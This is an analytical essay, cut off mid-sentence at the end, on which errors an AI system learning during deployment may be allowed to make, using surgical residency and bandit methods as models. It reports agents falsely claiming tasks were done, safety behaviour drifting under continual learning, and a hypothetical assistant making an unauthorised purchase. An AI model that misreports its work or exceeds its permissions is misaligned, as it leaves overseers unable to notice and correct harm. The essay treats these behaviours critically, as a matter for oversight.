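# Which errors are acceptable when an AI system learns on the job around people

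## How deployed AI systems learn, and why learning causes errors

Developers usually build an AI system in two stages. They first train it on large amounts of data, which sets its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds. Then they freeze the weights, test the system and deploy it, meaning they put it to work. Many systems now keep changing after deployment. Learning on the job means any lasting change in an AI system's behaviour that comes from its work after deployment, whether the change is in the weights, in stored notes or in a new version that its developers have tuned. Researchers mostly use the term continual learning, often in a narrower sense. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of essays on AI safety, uses it only for lasting updates that happen during deployment.

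Learning on the job is appealing because a coding assistant, for example, should stop making a mistake that a programmer has corrected a hundred times. But someone has to suffer a mistake before anyone can correct it, and once a system is deployed, that person may be a bank customer, a patient or a driver in the next lane. An affected person is anyone who may suffer from an error, whether a user or a bystander.

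Medicine has long had the same problem with beginners. A new doctor leaves medical school with little experience, then spends several years as a resident, a qualified doctor in training who examines and treats real patients. A senior doctor, called the attending, is responsible for those patients, reviews the resident's work, steps in when it goes wrong and allows more independence as the resident improves. The resident's inexperience puts current patients at some risk, but treating them makes the resident a better doctor for later patients. The resident is the learner and the attending is the supervisor. The same terms apply to an AI system that is still learning and the human who watches, approves, corrects or takes over from it.

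### Live weight updates, memory, and tuning after review

A system can learn by changing its own weights while it serves people. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft did this with a program that matches drivers to riders and revises its estimates from the results. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper in favour of such learning, cites Lyft's program as a success, along with Cursor's live training of the model that suggests code in its editor.

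In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a general version for language models. Their system stores each conversation with a score from an automatic checker, trains a small add-on to the weights on a random sample of recent conversations, and loads the result into the running model. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had to follow complicated rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them. The unadapted model kept the rules in 27% of cases. After 100 scenarios, the best training method had raised this to 75%, while showing the model examples from past scenarios without changing its weights gave 24%. With one of the other training methods, when the system reused old conversations for too long, training became unstable and performance collapsed.

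A system that learns through memory does not change its weights. It writes notes about what worked and what failed, and looks them up when a similar case arises. A human can read these notes and delete them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares deleting a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery.

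AI systems may also learn less from keeping notes than from having their weights trained. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave AI systems a stream of 200 grid puzzles, penalised them for every wrong answer and every worked example they requested, and then tested them on new kinds of puzzle. Systems that kept notes did little or no better on the new kinds than the same systems with their notes wiped. A small model whose weights the researchers had trained during the stream had 29% lower penalties. However, that model learned by imitating a stronger one, which a workplace may not have. Lenton and colleagues had no success with the families of methods that Fallah and colleagues had used.

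Tuning after review separates learning from use. Engineers collect records of the system's work, train a new version away from the public, and release it if it passes their tests. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robots and other embodied systems, describes the cycle: log successes, failures and human takeovers; find gaps in the system's abilities; collect experience aimed at those gaps; update offline; check old skills and safety constraints along with the new skills; and deploy only once the results meet thresholds fixed beforehand. American medical regulation has a form of this. Final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers planned changes to AI-enabled devices. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), a manufacturer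 with a predetermined change control plan can update a device after approval without a new application for each change the plan covers.

For the people affected, the most important difference between these routes is probably who sees a lesson before anyone depends on it. When a system is tuned after review, an engineer sees the lesson first. With live weight updates or memory, there may be no such check, and a lesson can reach every copy of the system at once, whereas a medical resident who draws the wrong conclusion from a case applies it to one patient at a time.

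### Exploration, baseline and regret

Suppose the established way of handling some kind of case succeeds 80% of the time. This method is the baseline against which people compare the learner's results. Somebody proposes another method, but nobody knows how good it is. The learner can find out by using it on real cases. This is exploration, which means trying an action whose result is uncertain, partly to find out what it does.

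Suppose the learner tries the new method 100 times. If its true success rate is 70%, the trial produces about 30 failures where the usual method would have produced 20, so finding out that the new method is worse takes about 10 extra failures. If the true rate is 90%, the trial prevents about 10 failures, and switching to the new method prevents about 1,000 more over the next 10,000 cases.

The standard measure for this kind of accounting is regret, the total shortfall against the best choice. Write $\mu^*$ for the success rate of the best available method and $\mu_t$ for the rate of the method the learner uses in case $t$. The expected regret after $T$ cases is

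$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_t).$$

If the new method succeeds 70% of the time, the usual method is the better choice, and the 100-case trial adds a regret of 100 × 0.10, or 10. If the new method succeeds 90% of the time, the trial adds no regret, but every case handled the usual way adds 0.10. A cautious system that never tries the new method would then cause 1,000 avoidable failures in 10,000 cases. Reviewers won't be able to pick these out from incident reports, because each looks like an ordinary failure of the usual method.

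If 70% and 90% are the only possibilities, the trial adds 10 failures in the worse case and prevents 1,010 in the better one. Judged only by total failures, it is therefore worth running if the better case has more than roughly a 1% chance.

Comparing total failures ignores luck, who is harmed, and whether the harm can be repaired. A 70% method will get more than 80 of 100 cases right about one time in a hundred, which can mislead the learner. Shrinking the trial to spare people makes this more likely. In a trial of only ten cases, a 70% method gets nine or ten right about 15% of the time, and a learner that adopts it on that evidence goes on to cause 1,000 extra failures over the next 10,000 cases. The ten extra failures also fall on people in the first hundred cases, while the benefits go to people who come later. These ten are exploratory errors, worse results that occur because the learner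 tried something uncertain instead of the best-known action, but afterwards nobody can tell which ten of the thirty failures they were. Comparing totals also assumes that later successes can make up for earlier failures, so it is of little use for irreparable errors, whose harm no later good performance can undo or make up for.

### Errors without any experiment

Deliberate trials are the most visible source of error and in one respect the easiest to manage, because people can decide how many to run. A system that never experiments will still make mistakes, because it may lack a fact that matters when it chooses what looks like the best action, or it may have drawn the wrong lesson from earlier cases.

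*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) measured how far feedback can remedy ignorance of the situation. In each of its 97 tasks, an AI agent serves a bank customer played by another language model. A task counts as solved if the bank's database ends up in the right state. The agent starts without the bank's rules and has to find them by searching about 700 policy documents. The baseline agent could search these documents but kept no memory between conversations. The learning versions had the same frozen weights, plus a store of written rules that the agent added to after each conversation. One learning version received only a right-or-wrong verdict on each attempt. The other also received the full sequence of correct actions after a failure. Every version attempted each task four times.

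Mistral Large, an open-weights model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts at baseline, 10.3% with the one-bit verdict and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections; the researchers didn't test it with verdicts alone, to save money. Corrections helped more because a verdict of "wrong" rules out one course of action without identifying the right one, so after a failure the verdict-only agent could record only what to avoid. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved at baseline, it solved 5 with verdicts and 22 with corrections.

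These gains mostly come after a failure. On the first attempt, while the store was still filling, the three versions of Mistral Large each solved only 5 to 9 tasks. All three solved the same share of tasks, about 3%, on all four attempts, because any task the agent learns by failing has already gone wrong once. In a real bank, that first failure would affect a customer.

The setting was also favourable, since the feedback was never wrong and the same tasks recurred. Each version ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution about such products. Across six kinds of work, from programming to forecasting disease outbreaks, keeping the whole history in the model's context beat the dedicated memory systems tested, though the benchmark did not include the one Tablan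 and colleagues used.

An agent that has learned a wrong lesson can do worse than an agent with no experience. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, let agents complete a task with a piece of software, changed one detail of the software without announcing it, and then gave them a similar task. In one case, a calendar service renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The experienced agent kept writing "attendees", even though it had been given the new definition. The service accepted the request and stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

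When the documentation did not explain what a value meant, agents new to the task succeeded 63% of the time, mostly because their default guess happened to be right. Valid experience raised the success rate to 100%, while out-of-date experience lowered it to 23%. Complete documentation raised new agents' success rate to at least 88%, but agents with out-of-date experience still succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time because they had stopped looking things up. In 347 of their 348 failures with complete documentation, they reported the task as done.

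A lesson that is right for one task can be wrong for similar ones, even if the world has not changed. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that looked for popular software projects and stored the advice to answer "N/A" if none passed a certain threshold. "N/A" was the right answer to the original task. Three related tasks did have projects to find, and with this note in memory the agent failed all eight attempts at each. A later version stored a proper search procedure instead and succeeded every time, but its designers had changed two things at once, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

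*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a cleaner test on simulated retail tasks. The researchers took cases where the AI's memory returned a lesson that humans had confirmed was false, and compared runs with and without that lesson. Removing it raised the success rate from 40% to 55%. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent also built taller towers after the researchers erased a false belief about tower-building from its notes.

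Errors of this kind can cause more errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a flawed past case, once stored, affects how an agent handles later cases, whose records are then added to the same store. Asawa and colleagues saw frontier systems keep early wrong beliefs even after feedback that their answers were incorrect.

A cap on the number of experiments is useful, but it addresses only one of the three sources of error. To avoid errors from ignorance, the system needs information or help from someone who has it. Someone also needs to inspect what the system has retained, in case it has learned the wrong lessons.

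### Whether a deployed system should stop learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a deployed system is usually a mistake, even though learning causes errors. Their claim concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. It assumes that the world is too complicated for the system to find the best way of acting, and that a trustworthy reward signal keeps arriving after deployment. Under these conditions, the system can always improve and always has new information to learn from, so the best learner never stops learning. Their exception is a checkers program that provably plays perfectly.

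Outside such closed games, they argue, a deployed system's environment changes in four ways. The system's own actions change it, as when a match sends a Lyft driver across town and alters which matches are possible next. Parts wear out, seasons turn and markets shift. Owners and regulators change their minds about the goal. Situations also arise that training didn't cover. Behdin and colleagues illustrate wear with a simulated pendulum, in which a program has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while the joint rusts and friction grows. Frozen copies of the program, which no longer learn, fail because at low friction they never learned the stronger pushes that a rusty joint requires. The copy that continues learning keeps the rod up. With an ordinary joint, copies frozen late enough do just as well.

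One reason to freeze a deployed model is that a safety test stays valid only as long as users get the model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Most users who push back when it refuses a request are legitimate, so it gradually refuses less. After some months, the original test of its refusals no longer describes how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

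Some evidence supports this worry. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that learning in use could bring back behaviours that the developer had removed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws a parallel with human work, where people paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time. It recommends that companies not give the general public access to systems whose behaviour can drift without limit.

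Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that a fixed system is no safe alternative, since it either degrades or needs human intervention. The four kinds of change do show that somebody must keep updating the system, but not that the updates must happen live. Engineers can tune it after review, which is the human intervention that Behdin and colleagues count as a risk. The real drawback of such tuning is delay, because between releases the system keeps making errors that a live learner might have stopped making. The case for live learning is therefore strongest where the world changes faster than engineers can retrain and retest. Lyft also tested its program before the worldwide rollout, in extensive experiments that switched back and forth between the old method and the new one.

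Updating a model badly causes problems of its own. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations came into use over five years. A model has to learn from data on each new configuration without forgetting the earlier ones still in production. Methods designed for this reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with a range of alternatives, including simply retraining on the new data.

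A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. The agents that fell from 100% to 23% in the tests by Xu and colleagues had the same weights throughout, and only the software around them had changed. Yet the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes memory from the learning it worries about because the model itself stays the same.

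## Deciding which errors may be allowed at all

Surgeons train beginners on real patients, so they have long had to decide which of a beginner's mistakes to forgive. In the 1970s the sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months among surgical residents at the University of Chicago, watching how their seniors dealt with error. In *Forgive and Remember* (1979), he sorted the errors into four kinds.

In a technical error, the resident knows what to do but does it badly, for example by putting a tube for keyhole surgery in the wrong place. A judgmental error is a wrong choice of treatment, such as operating on someone who needed only medicine. A normative error is a failure of duty. An essay from the Association for Academic Surgery gives the examples of a junior who doesn't tell a senior about an event and a trauma resident who sleeps through a pager. A quasi-normative error breaks a rule that only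 one senior surgeon holds. The essay describes two chest surgeons who trained its writer. One insisted on silk for securing chest tubes, the other on a synthetic thread, and neither would accept the other's method.

Surgeons expect technical and judgmental errors. The attending takes most of the responsibility for them, and the resident gets a chance to learn. Normative errors are more serious, according to the essay, because the doctor may have put personal needs above the patient's. They are more serious even when nobody was selfish, because the attending is often elsewhere and depends on the resident to call. The attending can repair a cut vessel if the resident reports it, but a resident who says nothing prevents the repair and gives the attending reason to doubt every earlier report that all was well.

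Honesty also affects how much independence trainees get. *Cultivating the Apprentice-Mentor Model for Minimally Invasive Gynaecology* cites a survey in which 120 surgeons said they most valued integrity, professionalism and work ethic in trainees. In another survey it cites, surgeons deciding whether to hand over an operation considered the trainee's trustworthiness more important than anything except the operation's risk.

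*What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* (2022) found in interviews that hospital staff separate forgivable lapses from unacceptable conduct. One person knew of a trainee who had done a procedure wrongly. Nobody had reported it, because the trainee was still learning and the patient had come to no harm. But if five trainees make the same mistake and a different colleague excuses each one without reporting it, nobody finds out that the teaching or the equipment is at fault. The people who supervise an AI system can forgive an error and still log it.

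Bosk's categories carry over fairly well to other work. *How psychotherapists handle treatment errors* applies three of them to therapists, with a breach of confidentiality as its example of a normative error, and replaces the quasi-normative category with "system errors". For an AI office assistant, entering the wrong date would be a technical error, and offering a refund when the customer needed a repair would be a judgmental one. Reporting an unfinished task as finished or using an account without authorisation would be a normative error. Sending a long email to the one manager who dislikes them might be a quasi-normative error. Supervisors should record such preferences separately, because a system that treats one manager's taste as a general rule will serve other managers worse.

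### When supervisors let a trainee fail

Bosk studied how surgeons respond after an error. In *Allowing Failure as an Unspoken Pedagogy in Residency Training*, Klasen (2024) studied supervisors' earlier decision to let a mistake happen when they see it coming. Klasen, a surgeon, interviewed 19 clinical supervisors from 11 institutions in Switzerland and Canada, in fields from surgery to psychiatry. They described 79 experiences of failure in training, some from their own time as residents.

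Only 48 of the 79 examples fitted the definition that Klasen and three colleagues drew from the interviews. A failure counts as allowed only if the supervisor notices that the trainee is about to make a mistake, can step in, and holds back because the trainee seems likely to gain more than the patient may lose. Seventeen supervisors said they did this, and the other two denied it but then gave examples that fitted. One supervisor estimated doing it about once a week.

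The longest account comes from an obstetrician supervising a junior doctor during a caesarean section. The junior doctor was confident, but the obstetrician could see that she was putting her hand in at an angle that would never get the baby out. The obstetrician said nothing, let her try and then took over. In the same situation the next night, the junior doctor had corrected her technique but misjudged how the baby was lying. The obstetrician let her fail again, for about 20 seconds, before taking over. Afterwards they went through the baby's position with a model pelvis.

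*Allowing failure so trainees can thrive*, Atkinson and Smink's editorial on the interviews, reduces the supervisors' reasoning to two conditions. The supervisor must be able to rescue the situation, and the risk to the patient must be acceptably small. In the interviews, both conditions depend heavily on the patient. One surgeon would probably let a trainee cut a poorly sealed artery if the patient were 18 and could tolerate losing 150 millilitres of blood, but not if the patient were five. A stomach and bowel specialist waits until the end of an ultrasound scan to mention a harmless liver growth that the trainee has missed, but points out a possible cancer at once. Another surgeon would never let a trainee cut the main vein into the liver, because the damage might be impossible to repair.

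Supervisors sometimes misjudge these conditions. The possible consequences they listed included pain, bleeding, poor wound healing, repeated needle punctures, overly deep sedation and delays in care. In 22 of the examples, the supervisor had planned to let the failure begin and then intervene. But one supervisor gave a trainee a single try at an unfamiliar way of doing a surgical step, and it caused a complication that they both had to fix. The patient recovered. The supervisor later wondered whether exhaustion had contributed, since it was the middle of a busy night.

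Klasen hoped to model how supervisors decide, but could not. Supervisors described weighing the patient, the trainee, their own condition and the surroundings, but they could reach opposite decisions in similar cases. The only consistent pattern was that danger to the patient outweighed everything else. One supervisor called the line between taking the risk and taking over "only a feeling". Klasen removed the word "deliberately" from the definition because so many decisions seemed intuitive.

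Relying on intuition is easier to defend when the supervisor is at the operating table and can take over in seconds. Nobody is there to step in when an AI system answers thousands of people a day, so its supervisors have to write down in advance which errors they will accept. Fatigue can affect a supervisor's intuition, but it at least doesn't change a written rule.

The interviews are good evidence that supervisors allow failures, but we can't conclude much from them about whether allowing failures works. Klasen recruited supervisors who were interested in the subject, most of whom already knew her, and they judged the results of their own decisions. Nobody checked what happened to the patients or what the trainees learned.

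### Whether errors teach better than instruction

Two randomised trials come closer to measuring the benefit. In *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024) taught emergency medicine residents to recognise bleeding and raised pressure in head scans. They randomly divided 212 residents from seven training programmes into three groups, which all spent an hour online with the same nine stored scans and written explanations. One group read each explanation first. The other two examined each scan and answered questions before any teaching. One of these two groups got hard questions, such as what type of bleeding it was and where, and the other got easy ones, such as whether there was any bleeding.

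On a test immediately after the course, the residents who had faced hard questions scored 60.6% on scans unlike those they had studied, those who had faced easy questions scored 45.2%, and those who had read the explanations first scored 40.9%. On familiar kinds of scan, all three groups scored between 73% and 76%. The gap between the easy-question and explanation-first groups was not statistically significant, so trying questions first did little good unless it led to mistakes. The researchers estimated that the number of errors made in training accounted for 87.2% of the advantage of hard questions over easy ones.

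That estimate may be too high. Hard questions also direct attention to more detail, which could help even a resident who answers them correctly. Only 64% of the hard-question group finished the test, compared with 80% of the explanation-first group, so some of those who struggled most may have dropped out, although the two sets of residents had similar recorded characteristics. A test within the next hour also can't measure what anyone remembers a year later.

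LeCompte, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *See one, do one, teach one*, tested the effect of independence rather than error. Fourteen senior medical students learned to sew blood vessels together. Half worked under constant supervision, while the other half were gradually given more independence and finally taught the procedure themselves. At the end, the independent group took an average of 14 minutes and 3 seconds, and the supervised group took 19 minutes and 9 seconds. The quality of their work was about the same, at 40.0 and 39.2 points out of 50, and both groups improved equally in a leak test. Atkinson and Smink cite this trial in support of giving trainees autonomy, but it is weak evidence. With seven students in each group, one or two unusual people can shift the average a lot, and the independent group ended up faster but no more skilled.

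No patient was at risk in either trial. Klasen cites similar findings from classrooms, where students who deliberately made errors and then corrected them learned more than students who tried to avoid errors. None of the 19 supervisors said they had led a trainee to make a mistake on a patient. So the best evidence that people learn from errors comes from settings where the errors hurt nobody, and it gives little reason to allow errors in treating patients.

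The scan trial is also evidence about people, and its residents read an explanation after every wrong answer, so they never had to learn from failure alone. Explanations matter for AI agents too, since those that Tablan and colleagues tested gained much more from corrections than from being told only whether they were right or wrong.

This suggests that a supervisor who sees an AI system about to make a mistake should usually stop it and show it the right action. The supervisors in Klasen's study held back partly because some lessons are physical. A trainee has to feel the needle hit bone to know the angle is wrong. A language model that is about to quote the wrong fee to a customer can get most of the lesson from the correction. Holding back makes more sense when the supervisor isn't sure the learner's way is worse. One supervisor tells trainees there are a hundred ways to put a joint back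 in place and lets them choose, as long as they can explain their choice.

### Practice without people

Simulation lets a learner fail as often as necessary. Walsh, Garg and colleagues (2017), in *Residents' perceptions of simulation as a clinical learning approach*, interviewed 12 residents three times each, before and after a course in examining the bowel with a camera. The course used a virtual-reality simulator and actors who played patients. One resident had practised stitching on a simulator hundreds of times before first doing it in an operation, and then loaded the needle and finished the task, though not smoothly. Another pointed out that with a real patient, the supervisor often takes over for safety after a single wrong attempt, so the trainee never finds out how to correct the mistake.

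The residents thought simulation was for beginners and for manual skills. They doubted that it could teach communication or complicated operations. Walsh and colleagues considered this view too narrow, and worried that residents who expect little from simulation will learn little from it. The caesarean sections seem to support Walsh and colleagues. On the second night the junior doctor failed because she couldn't picture how the baby was lying. The obstetrician then taught her this with a model, which they could have used a day earlier.

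Developers can give an AI system simulated users, as Tablan and colleagues did with their bank customers. They can also give it old records and compare what it would have done with what a human did. Or they can run it silently and have it decide every live case, while only the human's decision takes effect.

All these methods leave gaps. Suppose an assistant works through 1,000 old customer requests and agrees with the human staff on 920 of them. The records show how those turned out, but for the other 80 they show only the results of the human's choice. A reviewer may see that the assistant was plainly wrong in 60 of the 80, and it can learn from those without harming anyone. In the other 20, its choice might have been as good as the human's or better, and only a trial with real customers could show whether it was. Silent running has the same gap, because customers never see the assistant's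 messages and so can't react to them. Simulated customers do react, but they may be more patient than real ones.

This kind of practice should therefore come before any live learning. It removes many of the errors and leaves the supervisors with a short list of cases in which the system still has something to learn from people. Developers should be able to produce this list before they ask the public to tolerate mistakes.

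### A test for allowing an error

The medical experience can be turned into a test for AI systems, with three questions:

1. Is the harm small, and will someone notice it soon enough to stop it or undo it?
2. Could the system learn the same thing in simulation, from old records or by running silently beside a human?
3. Did the system stay within its permissions and report what it did?

Supervisors can answer the first two questions before the system starts work. They can check the third only afterwards, though they have to set the permissions and reporting rules beforehand.

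Stopping a harm is different from undoing it. A surgeon who clamps a bleeding vessel rescues the patient but doesn't restore the lost blood. A clerk who moves a wrong booking to the right day before the patient travels to the clinic reverses the error completely. Either is enough if the remaining harm is small. Whether it is small depends on who suffers it, as the surgeon with the 18-year-old and the five-year-old knew, so a supervisor can't approve a type of error without specifying who may be affected.

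A good chance of rescue isn't enough to make a potentially fatal error acceptable. If rescue works 99% of the time and the patient dies when it fails, a thousand such errors kill about ten people. A supervisor who lets trainees make one such error a week would take about 20 years to reach a thousand, while a widely used AI system could reach that number in a day.

Rescue also depends on people being able to speak up. *Is the "Surgical Personality" a Threat to Patient Safety?* (Bosk, 2006) discusses an operation on a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia. An X-ray technician and an anaesthetist both noticed that a guidewire seemed to have entered the boy's heart, but neither said anything because the surgeon was known for berating people who offered advice. Blood collected around the heart, the boy spent the night on a breathing tube in intensive care, and weeks later he needed another operation.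 Bosk contrasts this with aircraft carriers, where any member of the deck crew can wave off a landing. An AI system's error is rescuable in practice only if the nurse or clerk who spots it can stop the system without getting into trouble.

Supervisors should judge an error by the harm it could have caused. According to the Association for Academic Surgery's essay, surgeons tend to call a treatment decision wrong when the patient does badly, which misses mistakes that happen to do no harm. An AI system that overlooks an allergy has made the same error whether the patient dies or happens not to react.

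The table applies the test to six errors by an AI assistant in a clinic. In the first four rows, the assistant stayed within its permissions and reported its actions truthfully.

| Error | Harm and rescue | Practice without people | Conduct | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy message about opening hours | Slight annoyance; the patient notices at once and staff can apologise | Removes the worst messages, but real readers still react in unexpected ways | Acceptable | Allow |
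| Wrong appointment | Small for a routine visit if the patient gets a confirmation in time; possibly serious for an urgent one | Old bookings teach most of the rules | Acceptable | Allow for routine visits only |
| Missed allergy in a prescription | Possibly fatal; perhaps nobody notices until the patient takes the drug | Old charts teach the same lesson | Acceptable | Do not allow; a human checks every prescription |
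| Deleted patient record | Permanent without a backup; staff may not miss it for months | The assistant can practise on a copy | Acceptable | Do not allow; let it archive records, which staff can restore |
| Concealed failure | Unknown, because nobody knows that a rescue is needed | Staged failures can show whether it reports them | Breaks the reporting rule | Never allow |
| Unauthorised purchase | Often small and refundable | A simulated shop can teach spending limits | Exceeds its permissions | Do not allow, even if the shop gives a refund |

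Forbidding an error means that the assistant doesn't do that task alone. Either a human checks each result or the software blocks the action. Nobody can promise that the error will never happen, but if it does, the clinic should investigate how its safeguards failed and not treat the error as a normal part of learning.

Booking the wrong appointment is the hardest of the six errors to classify, because it can be trivial or dangerous. A week's delay hardly matters for a routine eye test but may matter a great deal for someone with a suspected tumour. If the assistant can't reliably tell the two apart, the clinic should treat every booking as urgent until a person has decided whether it is.

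A false report does the same damage whether or not the AI system had a motive to conceal anything. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an agent reported scheduling a meeting but had stored it with no participants. It may simply have failed to notice, but its report still left nobody with a reason to step in, and people missed the meeting. Supervisors should therefore compare an AI system's reports with something it doesn't write itself, such as the calendar. Whether the system "meant" to hide the failure matters for the repair, because one that hides failures to get a better score needs a different fix from one that never checked the result.

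*Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork* (2024), a review of errors in surgery, separates slips and mistakes from violations, in which people knowingly break a rule. According to the review, almost all violations are well meant, and many are workarounds that people need to get the job done. They can still cause serious harm, as when a surgeon carries on with a known hole in a glove. An assistant that buys printer ink to get a patient's letters out on time may have done what the office manager wanted, but it should still fail the test, because the clinic was assuming that the assistant couldn't spend money when it judged that its errors would be small. The manager may well decide afterwards to give it a small budget, but the assistant shouldn't make that decision itself.

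### Forgiving a machine without a conscience

One objection to borrowing from surgery is that surgeons forgive people, who can feel remorse. *Resolving Harmful Medical Mistakes* (Berlinger, 2011) traces the practice that Bosk observed to Jewish and Christian traditions, in which people are forgiven after they admit an error and try to make amends. A resident who makes an error describes it in front of colleagues and accepts extra tasks and closer supervision, and a senior surgeon then forgives the resident. An AI system can write a moving apology in a second, but nobody knows whether it feels any remorse, and it might write an equally moving one for something it didn't do.

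The objection is right that supervisors should ignore an AI system's apologies, but the test doesn't depend on remorse. A senior surgeon who lets a resident operate again is partly predicting that the resident will do better, and remorse is one of the few signs available. There are better signs for an AI system, because engineers can give a corrected system the same case a hundred times, with small changes, before it works on another patient's case, which no attending can do with a resident.

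Senior surgeons may not be granting forgiveness in the full sense. Berlinger points out that their ritual leaves out the patient, and agrees with the philosopher Charles Griswold that only the injured person can forgive. A senior surgeon can let the resident keep working, and the supervisor of an AI system can do the same for the system. The patient is still owed a truthful account, an apology and fair compensation. A machine can't make amends, so these have to come from the people who put it to work.

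The objection has some force where nobody is checking. A resident alone at night, with a problem that no rule covers, may call the attending because the patient looks unwell and the resident cares. Bosk cites the organisational theorist Karl Weick for the idea that shared values let leaders trust decisions they can't oversee. Developers try to train similar values into AI systems, but a supervisor has much less evidence of them than with a colleague of several years. It would be prudent to let an AI system learn only where independent records show what it did. That would rule out some work a hospital would give to a conscientious resident.

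### Whether harm may serve teaching

A more basic objection is that doctors must first do no harm, so they may never let a patient suffer for the sake of a lesson. Atkinson and Smink reply that error is inevitable. A doctor who has never handled a mistake under supervision will face the first one without a senior doctor there to help the patient. Protecting today's patients completely could therefore do more harm later. Klasen makes a similar argument and adds that wherever there are learners, some patients will get inexpert care.

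If the objection forbids all such harm, it also forbids residency, and without residency there would be no surgeons in a few decades. That is a strong reason to reject this version. A weaker version, that nobody may let a patient suffer for a lesson the learner could have learned another way, is much more plausible. It counts against the second caesarean section, because the learner could have learned the same lesson on the model pelvis, and it is the reason for the second question in the test.

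The reply is also weaker for AI systems than for doctors. Every surgeon has to learn separately and eventually retires, so some patients in each generation have to be treated by beginners. An AI system needs to learn a lesson only once, because its developers can copy the result. And a hospital considering whether to let an AI system learn to read scans usually has radiologists who can already read them, so patients won't go without if the system never learns. The hospital therefore has to show that the system is likely to become better, cheaper or more widely available than what patients have now, and by enough to justify the errors it makes while learning.

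Copying also makes each lesson more valuable, since a single correction can improve the care of everyone the system later serves. This strengthens the case for allowing small, reversible errors, but it is a dangerous argument for allowing serious ones, because with enough future patients it would justify almost any injury to a present one. The test's limit on harm therefore has to hold however many people would benefit. Even below that limit, a patient may reasonably object to being used for practice without their consent.

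## Setting a numerical limit on the errors

A clinic that has decided to tolerate wrong bookings for routine visits still has to decide how many. It needs an error limit, which is a number, fixed in advance, for how much worse than the baseline the learner may do. Neither the software nor an auditor could check a vaguer rule such as "a few". To set the limit sensibly, the supervisor needs some idea of how a new behaviour will turn out, and the easiest place to look is the record of past cases.

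### Estimating a new behaviour from old records

Suppose a clinic reminds patients of their appointments by text or by phone, choosing at random. Over its last 1,000 reminders, 480 of the 800 patients it texted turned up, as did 150 of the 200 it phoned. The clinic wants to know how many patients would turn up if an AI system phoned half of them. It can't estimate this from the plain average, because the records contain four texts for every call.

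Importance weighting corrects for this. It counts each record more heavily if the new system would have taken that action more often than the old one, and less heavily if it would have taken it less often. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the standard formula:

$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

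Here $x_i$ is the situation in case $i$, $y_i$ is the action the clinic took, and $r_i$ is the result, 1 if the patient turned up and 0 if not. The old policy, or rule for choosing actions, had probability $\pi_0$ of taking that action, and the new policy has probability $\pi$. Each text therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each call a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The estimated attendance rate under the new policy is (0.625 × 480 + 2.5 × 150)/1,000, or 67.5%, compared with 63% under the old policy, and the clinic gets this estimate without trying the new policy on any patients.

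The method fails when the records contain no example of the proposed action, because whether the action looks good or bad then depends on the scoring scale. Suppose the system proposes sending a nurse to every patient's home, which the clinic has never done. Every record gets a weight of zero, so the estimated attendance is zero, the worst possible score. If the clinic had scored a missed appointment as −1 and a kept one as 0, the estimate would still be zero, but that would be the best possible score.

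More records of the same kind don't help. In an example from Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, a good policy has a true average score of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7. If the bad policy takes unrecorded actions in 60% of cases, up to 0.6 points of its loss go uncounted, and the two policies can look equally good even with unlimited data. A developer can forbid unrecorded actions, guess their results from similar cases, or allow only policies that rarely use them. Sachdeva and colleagues found restricting the policies particularly effective, but the developer still wouldn't know how a home visit would turn out.

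Records with very few calls are nearly as bad. If the clinic had phoned only one patient in 500, 1,000 records would include about two calls. With two calls, the estimate for phoning everyone could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) therefore first checks its intensive care records, and treats the estimate for a strategy as unreliable if the strategy would discharge a kind of patient whom clinicians never discharged.

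The formula also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the old choices, which they often don't. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that the sickest patients get different treatments for reasons the record only partly captures. Similarly, if receptionists phone the patients who sounded forgetful, phoning will look less effective than it is. Old records are therefore most useful for comparing small changes to what people already do. Anything really new has to be tried on somebody, and someone then has to decide how often to try it.

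### A budget for trials

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out a rule for this. In a bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees the result of that action only. Their example is a fictional web company that wants to test new pages but can't afford, at any moment, to be more than 10% below what its usual page would have earned. The rule is

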